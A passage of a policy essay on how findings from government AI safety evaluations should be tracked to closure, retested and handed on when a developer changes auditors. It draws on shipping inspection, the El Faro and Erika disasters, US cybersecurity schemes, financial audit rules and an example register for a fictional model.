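The main objection is that even three short sentences can reveal sensitive information. If an auditor receives a "high" notice a week after its client submits a new model, it can guess which model failed. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the notice would learn that the model has a weakness worth looking for, and that American tests can detect it. The auditor might also reveal the finding indirectly, by suddenly asking the developer about hacking or by publishing a limited opinion.

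Evaluators can reduce this risk by sending notices in confidence and on a fixed schedule. If every auditor gets a statement each quarter, even when there is nothing to report, receiving one doesn't reveal that the evaluator has found a flaw. The contents might still reveal sensitive information, especially when a developer has submitted only one model. The evaluator could then delay the notice until the developer has fixed the flaw, up to a set time limit.

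Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues more broadly for secrecy. It says the reviews give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could be valuable for offensive as well as defensive hacking. This is a good reason to hide what a model can do and how officials measured it, but a weaker reason to hide a finding's existence from a single auditor bound to confidentiality, particularly when companies announce their own participation.

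The objection is weak when findings are restricted only for commercial reasons or because their details are dangerous, since a notice contains neither trade secrets nor prompts. The risk that a leaked notice could embarrass a developer or lower its share price doesn't justify leaving its auditor uninformed. The developer's contract with the evaluator might treat the existence of a test as confidential, so before testing begins, evaluators should get permission to send notices.

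Withholding even a notice of a classified finding is sometimes justified. Officials may have learned of the weakness from a spy, or it may affect a power grid that nobody can repair for months. Auditors should therefore receive at least a notice of every finding, with exceptions allowed only for classified ones. A senior official should record the reason for each exception and an expiry date, and a security-cleared inspector outside the testing body should review the list of withheld notices. The quarterly statement to auditors should then read "no findings that we can disclose" instead of "no findings", so that nobody concludes there were none.

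## Following a government finding until it is closed

Once an auditor has a complete finding, somebody still has to make sure that the developer repairs the fault. The closest working model is in shipping, where public inspectors report a ship's faults to the private company that certified it and enter the results in a database that inspectors in other ports can read.

### How port State control works

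A ship's owner registers it in a country, called the flag State, which must make sure the ship meets international safety rules. Flag States often delegate the surveys to a classification society, a private company that examines the ship and issues its safety certificates. A society doing this for a State is called a "recognised organisation" (RO). In a second check, called port State control, the country the ship is visiting sends its own inspectors aboard.

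Regional agreements coordinate the inspections. The Tokyo MOU has 22 member authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Paris MoU covers Europe and the North Atlantic. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists 35,546 inspections that year. Inspectors recorded 90,168 deficiencies, the shipping term for findings, and detained 1,255 ships.

An inspector checks the ship's certificates and general condition, then looks more closely wherever there are clear grounds to suspect a problem. Each deficiency gets a five-digit code. In the list from the Tokyo MOU (2025), for example, 01101 stands for a cargo ship's safety equipment certificate. The inspector then adds a code for the action required. These are some of the main ones in the Paris MoU's *Detention and Action Taken* (2026):

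| Code | Action | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rectified | An inspector has already checked it |
| 15 | Repair at the next port | The next port can, once notified |
| 16 | Repair within 14 days | The ship's master; no inspector has to check before departure |
| 17 | Repair before departure | The master, unless the ship is detained |
| 46 | Sail to an agreed repair port | Inspectors may board again after the expected arrival date |
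| 47 | Repair under a condition set by the classification society | The society |
| 81 | Temporary repair now, full repair by a set time | Depends on the terms agreed |

The inspector detains a ship if its deficiencies are serious enough to justify returning to check the repairs before it sails. For lesser faults, the inspector may order a repair and never learn whether the crew carried it out. But only a repair that an inspector has verified gets code 10, so readers can tell which repairs were confirmed and which were only ordered.

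With code 47, a public inspector in effect hands a deficiency to a private certifier, the ship's classification society. The society issues a "condition of class", which requires the owner to deal with the fault, and the inspector accepts this in place of an immediate repair. The code may be used only for structural, mechanical and electrical matters that fall exclusively under the society's own rules. If the fault breaches an international convention, the ship needs a condition from the flag State, or from a recognised organisation (RO) acting for it. The inspector can reject that condition if it doesn't take proper account of safety.

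The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has procedures that specify who must be told when a port State detains a ship. In the copy hosted by RISK4SEA, the port State notifies the flag State as soon as practicable and confirms any spoken notice in writing. It also notifies the RO that issued the relevant certificates, "where appropriate", and later tells both in writing that it has released the ship. If the ship sails with known deficiencies, the port State passes all the facts to the next port, the flag State and, where appropriate, the RO.

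Some flag States also learn of a detention from the ship's operator. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Port State Control Detentions* (2026) requires operators of Bahamian ships to report any detention immediately. The authority therefore has two sources and can ask questions if only one reports.

ClassNK's *Port State Control Annual Report* (2024) describes how the Japanese ship certifier responds when a port State detains a ship it has classed. Its surveyors examine the reported deficiencies and look for others, sometimes as thoroughly as in an annual survey. They send the port State inspector's report to head office, which investigates whether ClassNK's earlier surveys were at fault and, if so, corrects its practices. An AI auditor could likewise respond to a government finding by checking related safeguards and then its own previous work.

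Before a detained ship leaves, the port State verifies the repairs, preferably with another visit. Tokyo MOU members carried out 12,607 follow-up inspections in 2025, about 11% of them remotely. But 23,230 inspections had found deficiencies, so inspectors can't have followed up every one. Countries also seem to count follow-ups differently. Canada's Pacific ports recorded 30 detentions and only one follow-up, probably because Canadian inspectors log return visits in some other way.

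Members enter their reports in a shared database, which publishes results on the Tokyo MOU's website in real time. It links to the databases of several other regions, although the link to the Paris MoU database is temporarily suspended. A ship's whole record is valuable because some owners repair one fault after another without running a safer ship. In 2025, the Tokyo MOU listed 52 ships that had been detained at least three times in twelve months.

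### When a detention counts against the certifier

The Tokyo MOU's *Criteria for attribution of RO responsibility* sets out when inspectors should hold an RO responsible for a deficiency that led to a detention. A certificate that the RO issued or endorsed must cover the item, and the RO must have done the most recent survey for that certificate.

| Who issued the certificate | Who did the annual or intermediate survey | Can the RO be responsible? |
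|---|---|---|
| Flag State | Nobody | No |
| Flag State | Flag State | No |
| Flag State | RO | Yes |
| RO | Nobody | Yes |
| RO | Flag State | No |
| RO | RO | Yes |

The RO is therefore responsible only if it did the last survey. Even then, the inspector has to decide whether the RO could have found the fault. Serious corrosion or cracking in the ship's structure counts against the RO unless it clearly developed after the survey. A serious equipment fault counts if the survey took place less than 90 days earlier, with the same exception. After 90 days, it counts only if it clearly existed at the time of the survey. An RO isn't responsible for accidental damage, or for missing equipment that someone has probably stolen.

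In 2025, inspectors held the American Bureau of Shipping responsible for five of the 97 detentions of ships it had certified, ClassNK for 39 of 311, and the much smaller Union Bureau of Shipping for 12 of 33. The Tokyo MOU publishes these numbers under each certifier's name, so a careless certifier risks its reputation. The Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* uses almost the same test and adds that every notice to an RO should state whether the inspector holds it responsible.

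This publicity hasn't stopped every certifier from breaking the rules. In its report for 2024, the Tokyo MOU raised serious concerns about certain flag States and ROs that had extended certificates for longer than the conventions allow and carried out ineffective remote surveys.

A similar test would work for AI auditors. If a government evaluator breaks a safeguard that an auditor has approved, someone should ask whether the auditor's opinion covered that safeguard, whether anyone else had checked it since, and whether the weakness existed at the time of the audit. Comparing versions would suit AI better than a 90-day rule. If the evaluator and the auditor tested the same build with the same filter, the auditor could have found the weakness, unless the evaluator used an attack that nobody knew about then.

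The comparison with shipping has limits. A port inspector has the legal power to stop a ship from sailing, whereas the American testing centre examines models by agreement with their developers. AI auditors usually work for the developer under contract, while classification societies often act for a State. A ship with a broken fire pump endangers mainly the people on or near it, but a model with a broken safeguard can serve millions of users until the developer repairs it.

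### The El Faro

The US-flagged cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people on board. The US Coast Guard had delegated much of the ship's inspection to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a private organization, under the Alternate Compliance Program. Findings were therefore supposed to pass mainly from ABS to the Coast Guard, which was meant to check ABS's work.

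In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, attributed the sinking mainly to the captain. It found that he did too little to avoid the storm, didn't use the latest weather information and called the crew together too late. Contributing causes included the company's weak safety management and water that entered through an open hatch and unsecured ventilation openings. The case helps show what can go wrong when a public body delegates inspections, but it is poor evidence that record-keeping failures sink ships, because better inspection records wouldn't have changed the captain's course.

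The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation, which also reported in 2017, examined that delegation closely. After the sinking, Coast Guard inspectors looked at other ships in the program and found serious faults that earlier surveys had missed. On El Yunque, El Faro's sister ship, the ventilation trunks leading to the cargo holds had corroded badly. The wreck of El Faro lies more than four kilometres down, so investigators couldn't establish whether its trunks had been in the same condition.

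The Marine Board also found gaps in what the organisations told one another. The ship's operator, TOTE, had repaired lifeboat equipment and a boiler in the weeks before the last voyage without notifying ABS or the Coast Guard, so neither could check the work.

The board recommended that the Coast Guard publish an annual report on American ships. The report would include a method for linking each order that kept a ship in port with any classification society that had missed or misjudged the fault. The Tokyo MOU already did this for foreign ships. The Coast Guard's commandant accepted that its oversight of the societies had fallen short. In 2018 Congress required the Coast Guard to have an office that oversees the organisations acting on its behalf, and the Coast Guard now publishes annual figures on the American fleet.

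AI evaluators and auditors could make the same mistake. An evaluator may assume that the auditor is monitoring a repair, while the auditor assumes that the evaluator would have reported any problem. The developer, like TOTE, may change something without telling either of them.

### FedRAMP and CMMC

Two US government cybersecurity schemes have stricter rules for tracking repairs than port State control. In both, information goes mainly from private assessors to the government, the reverse of an AI handoff, but someone must still decide when a fault is fixed.

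FedRAMP approves cloud services, such as online storage, for use by federal agencies. A private assessor tests the provider's security, and the provider then keeps a "plan of action and milestones", a list that gives each weakness an identifier, a responsible contact, repair steps, a planned completion date and a status. Under FedRAMP's traditional rules, providers send agencies an updated list every month and have 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. FedRAMP began introducing a more automated process in 2025, so newer approvals may follow different rules.

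The provider can mark a weakness as closed, and the assessor checks closed items at the next annual assessment. A mistaken closure could therefore go unnoticed for months. However, the provider needs the government's approval to treat a weakness as a false alarm or to leave it unrepaired because a fix would disrupt the service.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors that handle sensitive information. At its middle level, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements, and for many contracts a private assessor must confirm that it does. A contractor that scores at least 80% can receive a conditional status and list its remaining faults in a plan of action, but it can't postpone the most important requirements. It then has 180 days to fix everything on the list and have a private assessor verify the fixes. If it misses the deadline, the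 conditional status expires.

| | Port State control | FedRAMP (traditional rules) | CMMC (middle level, outside assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main flow of findings | Public to private | Private to public | Private to public |
| Time allowed | Until departure, the next port, 14 days or an agreed date | 30, 90 or 180 days, by risk | 180 days for the whole list |
| Who accepts the repair | An inspector for serious faults, often the master for minor ones | The provider at first; an assessor checks later | An assessor |
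| If the deadline passes | Extra inspection or continued detention | Agencies can demand action or withdraw approval | Conditional status expires |

CMMC's deadline has more force because it takes effect without anyone deciding to punish the contractor. Where officials have to act each time, a busy office may let late repairs accumulate. But a fixed period also allows the same time for hard and easy repairs, and a contractor close to the limit has a reason to choose the quickest fix that will pass.

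### Rules for an AI findings register

These schemes suggest four rules for a findings register, the numbered list of all findings with their owners, due dates, status and evidence.

Each finding needs one owner at the developer, a named person or post responsible for the repair. If a finding needs repairs by two teams or organisations, the evaluator should split it in two. The register should separately name whoever will check the repair. Before a handoff, this is normally the evaluator, and afterwards it is the auditor.

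Each finding also needs a due date, with an automatic response when it passes. Paris MoU inspectors can board a ship again once it should have reached its repair port, even if no one has complained. An AI register could mark a late finding "overdue" and notify the evaluator and the developer's board. The person who checks the repair may extend the date, but the register should keep the old date and the reason for the change.

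A finding should close only on evidence, normally the result of the closure test written into the original record. If a developer says it has deployed a fix, the finding's status should be "repair reported", not "closed". A developer that switches off the affected feature has made a temporary repair, like those under code 81, and still has to make a permanent one.

Lastly, whoever is responsible for the repair must not also close the finding. Most developers don't want to leave a dangerous weakness in place, but they have products to release, and an engineer who has spent a month on a filter will be inclined to believe that it works. An auditor paid by the developer may feel some of the same pressure. For serious findings, the evaluator should therefore receive the auditor's evidence before closure and have a short time to object.

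Testing bodies are short of staff, so if an outsider has to verify every small repair, findings may stay open merely because nobody has had time to check them. In shipping, the master handles minor faults, and an AI register could use a similar arrangement. The developer could mark minor findings "repair reported", and the auditor could test a random sample. If any sampled repair failed, the auditor would check the rest. A minor finding would count as closed only once the auditor had tested the repair or accepted it based on the sample.

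### A closed finding reopens

Take the fictional finding against the model Larch 3, whose biological-weapons safeguard failed in 14 of 200 attempts. The register might show this history:

| Date (2026) | Event | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Evaluator records 14 failures in 200 attempts; repair due 17 April | Open |
| 15 April | Developer reports that it has deployed filter version 6 | Repair reported |
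| 27 April | Evaluator's retest finds 2 failures in 200 | Awaiting decision |
| 1 May | A senior evaluator who took no part in the retest accepts the result | Closed for this build and filter |
| 1 June | Evaluator hands the finding to the auditor, who agrees to follow it up | Closed for this build and filter |
| 14 September | Developer releases Larch 3.1 with the same filter | Reopened: retest needed |
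| 30 September | Auditor's retest finds 19 failures in 200; repair due 14 October | Open |
| 12 October | Developer reports that it has deployed filter version 7 | Repair reported |
| 20 October | Auditor's retest finds 3 failures in 200 | Awaiting decision |
| 26 October | Auditor accepts the result; evaluator has no objection | Closed for Larch 3.1 and filter 7 |

Nobody had changed the filter in September, but the new model followed long conversations better and could piece together requests that Larch 3 had lost track of. The failure rate was 9.5% (95% interval 6–14%), and the entire interval is above the developer's promised limit of 5%.

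The favourable retest covered only Larch 3, so it no longer justified keeping the finding closed after the new build. The evaluator had given the auditor the finding while it was closed. If it had sent only its open findings, the auditor would have had no reason to retest the safeguard in September.

The auditor reopened the old entry under its original identifier, so the register shows that the weakness came back. With a new entry, the register would have shown two separate weaknesses, each of which the developer had repaired within a month.

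Repeated retests can also mislead. With 200 attempts, the closure test's 5% limit on the upper end of the interval allows three failures (4.3%) but not four (5.03%). A safeguard with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would have just under a 1% chance of passing a single retest by luck. If the developer could take the test five times and submit its best result, that chance would rise to more than 4%.

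A good repair can also fail by chance. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would fail this test about one time in seven, so refusing all further retests would be unfair. The register should instead show every retest, including failures. If the developer asks for another retest without changing anything, the auditor should combine the new results with the old ones.

Reopening findings after every update would be a heavy burden for a developer that updates its model weekly. But marking a finding "retest needed" doesn't accuse the developer of anything, and software can run many of the tests before a release. The auditor could retest serious findings at every new build and minor ones together once a month.

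### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic publishes a register of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software. It is a rare public example of a register with thousands of AI-related findings, although these concern ordinary software rather than the safety of AI models, and pass from a private company to the people who maintain each program. The register covers only part of Anthropic's security work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Project Glasswing, which gave outside organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models, separately found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

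Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has reviewed the ledger several times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the counts from a review based on the update of 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
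| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers and that fixes had stalled. Without the ledger, outsiders would have struggled to examine this, because a company can announce how many flaws it has found without saying how many remain open. The ledger also reveals mistakes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company doesn't delete entries, even those it withdraws, and that three of its totals fell in November after it discovered many duplicates.

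The register also lists severity ratings from Anthropic's model Claude, outside security firms and maintainers, so readers can compare them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A register with a single severity field would have hidden this difference.

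The number of fixes is harder to interpret. On the day the ledger showed 217 fixed flaws, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard counted 629 that maintainers had patched. The counts probably differ because the two sources use different rules for assigning a status. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, so that attackers can't exploit it before users install the patch. The dashboard lists 5,087 reported flaws, almost exactly the sum of the ledger's "fixed" and "reported" entries. So about 400 of the 4,866 flaws the ledger lists as reported have probably been patched already.

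Critics and defenders can also choose different denominators. The 217 fixed flaws are 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models have produced, but people have reviewed only a fraction of those candidates. The 629 patched flaws are 12% of those reported to maintainers. Neither percentage measures how quickly maintainers repair genuine flaws, since some reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside firm's review, and warns that these may include false positives.

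Dates can also mislead. By September, Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so its public disclosure dates for flaws didn't match the days when readers could first see them. The number marked fixed rose by only 15 between Garrity's reviews in September and November. Maintainers might have been slow, Anthropic might have been slow to update the ledger, or many patched flaws might still have been inside their disclosure windows.

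Even an accurate count of patches wouldn't be a count of closed findings in the sense used for Larch 3. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when a patch appears after its report. Nobody has to confirm that the patch works, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed it. The fields it describes also don't include a person responsible for the repair or a deadline. That is understandable, because Anthropic can't give orders to volunteers, but nobody can tell from the ledger which repairs are late.

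A government evaluator that publishes a register could avoid some of this confusion by defining each status beside the totals and adding a status for "repaired, details not yet public". It should also give the date of each repair separately from the date it updated the entry.

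## Transferring open findings when the auditor changes

A finding can also be lost after it reaches an auditor if the developer then hires a different one. The new auditor may not know that a repair is late, and the old auditor no longer has the developer as a client to press. Under Illinois's annual audits, a developer could pick a new auditor each time.

Developers will probably change auditors mostly for ordinary reasons, such as price, expertise or a conflict of interest, but some may want to escape a finding. Shipowners have done this often enough that the industry calls it "class hopping". An owner facing an expensive repair moves the ship to another classification society, hoping for easier terms. MarineLink's *ABS, DNV, LR Take Action* describes a 25-year-old ship that, according to Lloyd's Register, needed four major repairs. The owner announced a move to another society within an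 hour of hearing this.

### How a ship changes classification society

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) has a procedure, known as PR1A, that makes a ship's unfinished repairs follow it to the new society. Findings pass from one private company to another, and the flag State has a chance to step in. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), the eighth revision, sets out these steps:

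1. The owner asks the new society in writing to take the ship, and authorises it to get the ship's status from the old society. The new society tells the owner in writing which surveys and repairs have to come first.
2. Within two working days of the owner's request, the new society notifies the old one and attaches the authorisation.
3. Within two working days of receiving that notice, the old society sends a full list of overdue surveys and conditions of class, with their due dates. If the list is vague, the new society can demand an explanation in English.
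4. Within a month, the old society provides its survey records, including measurements of how much steel the hull has lost to corrosion. It also passes on records it received in earlier transfers, back to July 2001.
5. The new society surveys the ship itself, even if the old records show that every survey is up to date.
6. The new society may issue an interim certificate, which lets the ship trade, only after someone has dealt with every overdue item and the flag State has had three working days to give instructions.
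7. Within a month of issuing that certificate, the new society tells the old one when, where and how each overdue item was settled.
8. Before the ship finally enters its class, the new society reviews the old records. Within a month of final entry, it sends the old society an itemised account of what it has done, and still has to do, about each condition. It also confirms the entry to the flag State.

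Revision 11 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025). The revisions since the eighth changed how surveyors inspect certain tanks, added plans that owners of passenger ships must supply, and clarified a term, so these steps and deadlines should still apply. Revision 12 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and concerns a safety barrier on gas carriers, according to the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Requirements of IMO and IACS which enter into force after 1 July*.

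Under PR1A, an item is "overdue" if its deadline had passed when the old society received the request for the ship's status. Overdue items must be settled before the ship can trade under the new society. An "outstanding" item is not yet due. It transfers with its original due date, and the owner must complete it as the old society specified. The new society therefore can't attract customers by offering more time or a cheaper repair.

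For a ship aged 15 years or more, the old society itself must clear the overdue items. This removes much of the point of class hopping, because the owner has to satisfy the surveyors it wanted to leave. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) requires the old society to clear all conditions on Liberian-flagged ships, overdue or not, whatever the ship's age. If a condition can't be closed in time, it can be postponed only with the authority's agreement.

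The old society has a month to provide its full records, but the new society can issue the interim certificate before they arrive. A ship may therefore trade for weeks under a society that has seen the list of faults and made its own survey but hasn't read the evidence behind the list.

### Silence and late findings

If the old society doesn't send its list within three working days, the new society may use a copy of the ship's status supplied by the owner. The new society must still meet the other requirements and remind the owner that the conditions of the transfer still apply. This fallback stops an old society from keeping a customer by not answering. But it relies on the owner, who has the most to gain from an incomplete list and might hand over a status report that predates the latest survey.

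Some faults are reported late because a surveyor examined the ship just before the owner asked to change societies. The old society must tell the new one about any survey whose report it is still waiting for, and has a month after sending the list to add the findings. If an added item is overdue and the ship is already trading on an interim certificate, the relevant society must deal with it at the first port of call. Otherwise the new society must withdraw the certificate at once, unless the owner agrees to sail straight to a suitable port without further trading.

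An owner might also try to leave one society, wait, and apply to another as if the ship had no history. Both societies' duties therefore continue for six months after the old society withdraws class. The old society also reports the withdrawal to a shared database. If the old society has clear grounds to believe that the new one skipped a step, it must raise this. IACS has a complaints procedure for disputes the two can't settle.

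### The Erika

The oil tanker Erika broke in two and sank off Brittany on 12 December 1999, carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The spill fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The French commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM) counted eight names, three flags, four managers and four classification societies in the ship's 24 years. All four societies belonged to IACS. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* warned that so many changes risked breaks in the ship's maintenance.

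The Erika last changed classification societies in June 1998, from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. A RINA surveyor had already examined the ship in Turkey, found deficiencies in nearly everything, and decided it needed major repairs before RINA could accept it. Bureau Veritas issued a certificate valid for a few days so that the ship could reach a repair yard in Montenegro. The yard replaced over 100 tonnes of steel, according to The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions*, and RINA gave the ship its highest class.

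RINA therefore knew it was taking on a ship in poor condition, so the finding was not simply lost in the transfer. The societies already had a transfer agreement, and both RINA and Bureau Veritas maintained that they had followed IACS rules. But MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000) reported the official enquiry's conclusion that the ship would not have broken up if it had been as seaworthy as classification societies were claiming 20 days earlier. Parts of it were 30–50% corroded, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *French report says corrosion weakened the tanker Erika* (2000). French courts later convicted RINA, among others, over the pollution.

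The Erika also had an open finding when it sank. Its conditions of class required new measurements of the steel within two months, and that deadline hadn't passed, so under PR1A the item was outstanding rather than overdue. Liberia's rule seems safer to me than PR1A's because a fault can become dangerous before the deadline for dealing with it.

The disaster led governments and societies to tighten the transfer rules. In March 2000 the European Commission proposed making the main parts of the societies' agreement compulsory for every society the EU recognises, including those outside IACS. It named class hopping as the practice to stop, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2000). The American Bureau of Shipping suggested limiting transfers of ships over 15 years old, according to MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas To Suggest Safety Rules To French Government*,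 and PR1A now uses the same age threshold. The three working days for the flag State also come from EU law.

### How well the ship procedure works

There is little direct evidence on whether the rule changes kept owners from avoiding repairs. IACS's history of PR1A describes problems that its members and regulators noticed, but doesn't give the number of repairs owners avoided before and after the changes.

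Several of those problems involved missing documents. Before the 2012 revision, a ship's old society sometimes sent the report of the last major survey without the steel measurements, arguing that the owner should supply them. IACS rewrote the rule to name the measurements. In 2024 it added the passenger-ship plans because the European Commission was concerned that essential plans, such as the fire control plan, were sometimes unavailable after a transfer. Delays also seem to occur, since from January 2027 a related procedure for ships that add a second society will include steps for when the first society is slow to send the ship's status.

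These corrections suggest that societies use the procedure and notice when it fails. They also show that "send the records" is too vague an instruction, because an organisation that has just lost a customer may interpret it narrowly.

PR1A binds only classification societies subject to IACS's quality scheme, so a shipowner can still look for a society outside it. A voluntary agreement among the best-known AI auditors would have the same weakness. A developer could hire a firm that never signed, unless the law or a licensing body required every auditor to follow the procedure.

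### Company accounts

Financial auditors also pass information from one private firm to another, but their rules rely on questions and publicity more than on repairs. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 2610, an auditor in the United States must question its predecessor before finally accepting a listed company as a client. It asks about:

- management's integrity
- disagreements over accounting or auditing
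- what the predecessor told the company's audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and weak internal controls
- why the predecessor thinks the company is changing auditors

The company must give the old auditor permission to answer the new auditor's questions. If it refuses, the new auditor must ask why and consider what the refusal implies before taking the job. The old auditor should answer promptly and fully. If it holds something back, for instance because of a threatened lawsuit, it must say that its answer is limited so that the new auditor doesn't mistake a guarded reply for a clean record.

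A listed company that changes auditors must also announce the change publicly within four business days, on a form filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements between them during the last two financial years and since, including those they resolved. It must ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly.

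An AI developer could easily do the same. A company that dismissed its auditor a week after a failed test would have to explain why, and the old auditor could contradict it. But the rules don't require a company to give its reason for the change if it had no reportable disagreement, so it can dismiss a strict auditor before a disagreement arises.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

When a medical device manufacturer in the EU changes its notified body by agreement, Article 58 of the Medical Device Regulation requires the agreement to cover the date when the old certificates become invalid, the transfer of documents, and the date when the new body takes over. The old body has to be a party only "where practicable". The Article doesn't mention unresolved faults, so their transfer depends on how carefully the parties define "documents". Under a separate rule, manufacturers must also tell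 a new notified body if another one has refused the same application, or if they withdrew it before a decision.

The EU AI Act has no article on developers that change notified body by choice. Article 36 covers only notified bodies that stop work or lose their designation.

A notified body that plans to stop assessing AI systems must tell developers at least a year ahead. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it stops if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The replacement must fully assess the systems before issuing new certificates.

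If the authorities suspend, restrict or withdraw a body's designation, the body must inform the developers concerned within 10 days. After a withdrawal, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, with possible extensions, if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another body takes over immediately. This does not apply to certificates that the old body should not have issued.

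The authorities must also secure the old body's files and make them available to other public authorities on request. Article 36 doesn't give the same access to the replacement body, which must assess the whole system again and might do so without knowing where its predecessor found faults.

| | Ships (PR1A) | US company audits | EU medical devices | EU AI Act, notified body lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
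| Who approaches the predecessor? | New society | New auditor | The parties, where practicable | No stated duty |
| What happens to open findings? | Overdue ones settled first; others keep their dates | Predecessor answers questions | Left to the agreement | Full new assessment |
| What if the predecessor is silent? | New society may use the owner's copy | New auditor weighs the risk of accepting | Change can go ahead | Authorities secure the files |

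### The case for a fresh look

There is a reasonable argument for not showing the old auditor's file to the new one. The new auditor may test a safeguard less thoroughly after reading that it passed, or distrust a developer's honest answers after reading that the developer was evasive. Financial audit regulators have a similar concern. The EU generally requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions, and US rules require a new lead audit partner after five.

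But an auditor who ignores the file can miss a known fault. A new auditor of the fictional model Larch 3 might happen to choose the attack method that never succeeded and wrongly conclude that the safeguard worked.

The older professions combine the two approaches. PR1A requires a new survey, which is more demanding for older ships, ranging from the equivalent of an annual check for a ship under five years old to a full special survey at 20 years. The new society may accept its predecessor's steel measurements if they are recent enough, but must take some of its own to check them. In company audits, the new auditor can read the old auditor's files but can't cite the old auditor's work as support for its own opinion.

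A new auditor can protect its independence by reading the inherited file in stages. It should see the open findings on the first day, because users may already be at risk. It can then write its own test plan before reading the previous auditor's favourable results, and afterwards add any tests that the file shows it overlooked.

If the new auditor decides that an inherited finding is wrong, it should be able to withdraw the finding, but only after recording its evidence and giving the old auditor and the government evaluator a chance to reply. The entry should stay in the register, marked "withdrawn".

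### A transfer procedure for AI findings

The procedure below takes its order from PR1A and its public notice from company audits. It also requires the new auditor to ask government evaluators directly, so that a finding can still reach the new auditor if both the developer and the old auditor leave it out. The deadlines are judgements, since nobody has tried such a system in AI.

| Deadline | Who acts | Action |
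|---|---|---|
| With the request to a new auditor | Developer | Authorises the old auditor and all government evaluators to release findings |
| 2 working days after the request | New auditor | Asks the old auditor and each evaluator separately for their lists |
| 4 working days after the request | Developer | Announces the change and any disagreements; publishes the old auditor's reply when it arrives |
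| 5 working days after the new auditor asks | Old auditor and evaluators | List open and closed findings, due dates and unfinished tests |
| 1 month after the new auditor asks | Old auditor | Provides the evidence behind its list |
| Before any favourable opinion on the safeguard | Old auditor or evaluator | Checks the repair of each open, high-severity finding |
| 5 working days before the new auditor signs | Evaluators | Can object to how it has treated their findings |
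| 1 month after taking over | New auditor | Confirms in writing what it has done, and will do, about each finding |

The old auditor has five days to provide its list, compared with two in shipping, because it may have to remove dangerous details. The check on serious repairs applies whether or not they are overdue, because the Erika sank before its repairs were due. If the old auditor has closed down, lost its licence or fallen out with the developer, the evaluator should do the check or appoint someone else to do it.

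If Larch 3's developer had replaced its auditor on Monday 5 October 2026, five days after the safeguard failed its September retest, the new auditor would have written to the old auditor and the evaluator by 7 October. It would have received both lists by 14 October, the day the repair was due. If the developer had reported a new filter on 12 October, the old auditor would still have had to test it, so the developer would have gained nothing by changing auditors.

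There are few government testing bodies, so the new auditor can ask all of them for a list of open findings, including any bodies that the developer hasn't mentioned. It should then compare these lists with those from the old auditor and the developer. If a finding appears on only one list, the mismatch may be a clerical error or someone may have hidden the finding, and the new auditor should find out which before signing anything. If an evaluator can't share a finding, it can send a notice saying only that the finding exists.

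If the old auditor doesn't reply, the new one can start from the developer's copy, as in shipping, but shouldn't close a serious finding on that basis. It should state in its report whom it asked, when, and who didn't answer. The old auditor and the evaluators should have a month to add results from tests that were under way when the auditor changed. If a late result contradicts an opinion the new auditor has already published, the auditor should correct the opinion within seven days, the period the draft Great American AI Act allowed for supplemental reports.

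The old auditor's duties need to last longer than the six months in PR1A. With annual audits, a developer could dismiss one auditor in January and not need another until the end of the year. The duties should continue until a new auditor has confirmed in writing that it has taken over every open finding. Until then, the evaluator's register should still list the old auditor as responsible for checking the repairs.

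A ship without a valid certificate can lose its insurance and its access to ports, whereas a developer can usually keep selling a model while its auditor withholds a favourable opinion. The procedure would therefore work best as a condition of an auditor's licence, backed by a regulator that could penalise a developer for refusing authorisation. Until the law provides for this, developers and auditors can put the same terms in their contracts, ideally when they first sign, because a developer that has just received a bad finding has less reason to agree.

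## Keeping records unaltered and available

An auditor who takes over a findings register needs to know that nobody has secretly changed it and that the evidence behind it still exists. The organisation that keeps the register has to provide for both from the first entry, because nobody can later reconstruct a history that has been overwritten.

### What an audit trail records

Every entry in an audit trail should give the time, the person responsible, their organisation and the version of the finding. The table shows what else to record for each kind of event, using the fictional finding about Larch 3's biological-weapons safeguard as an example.

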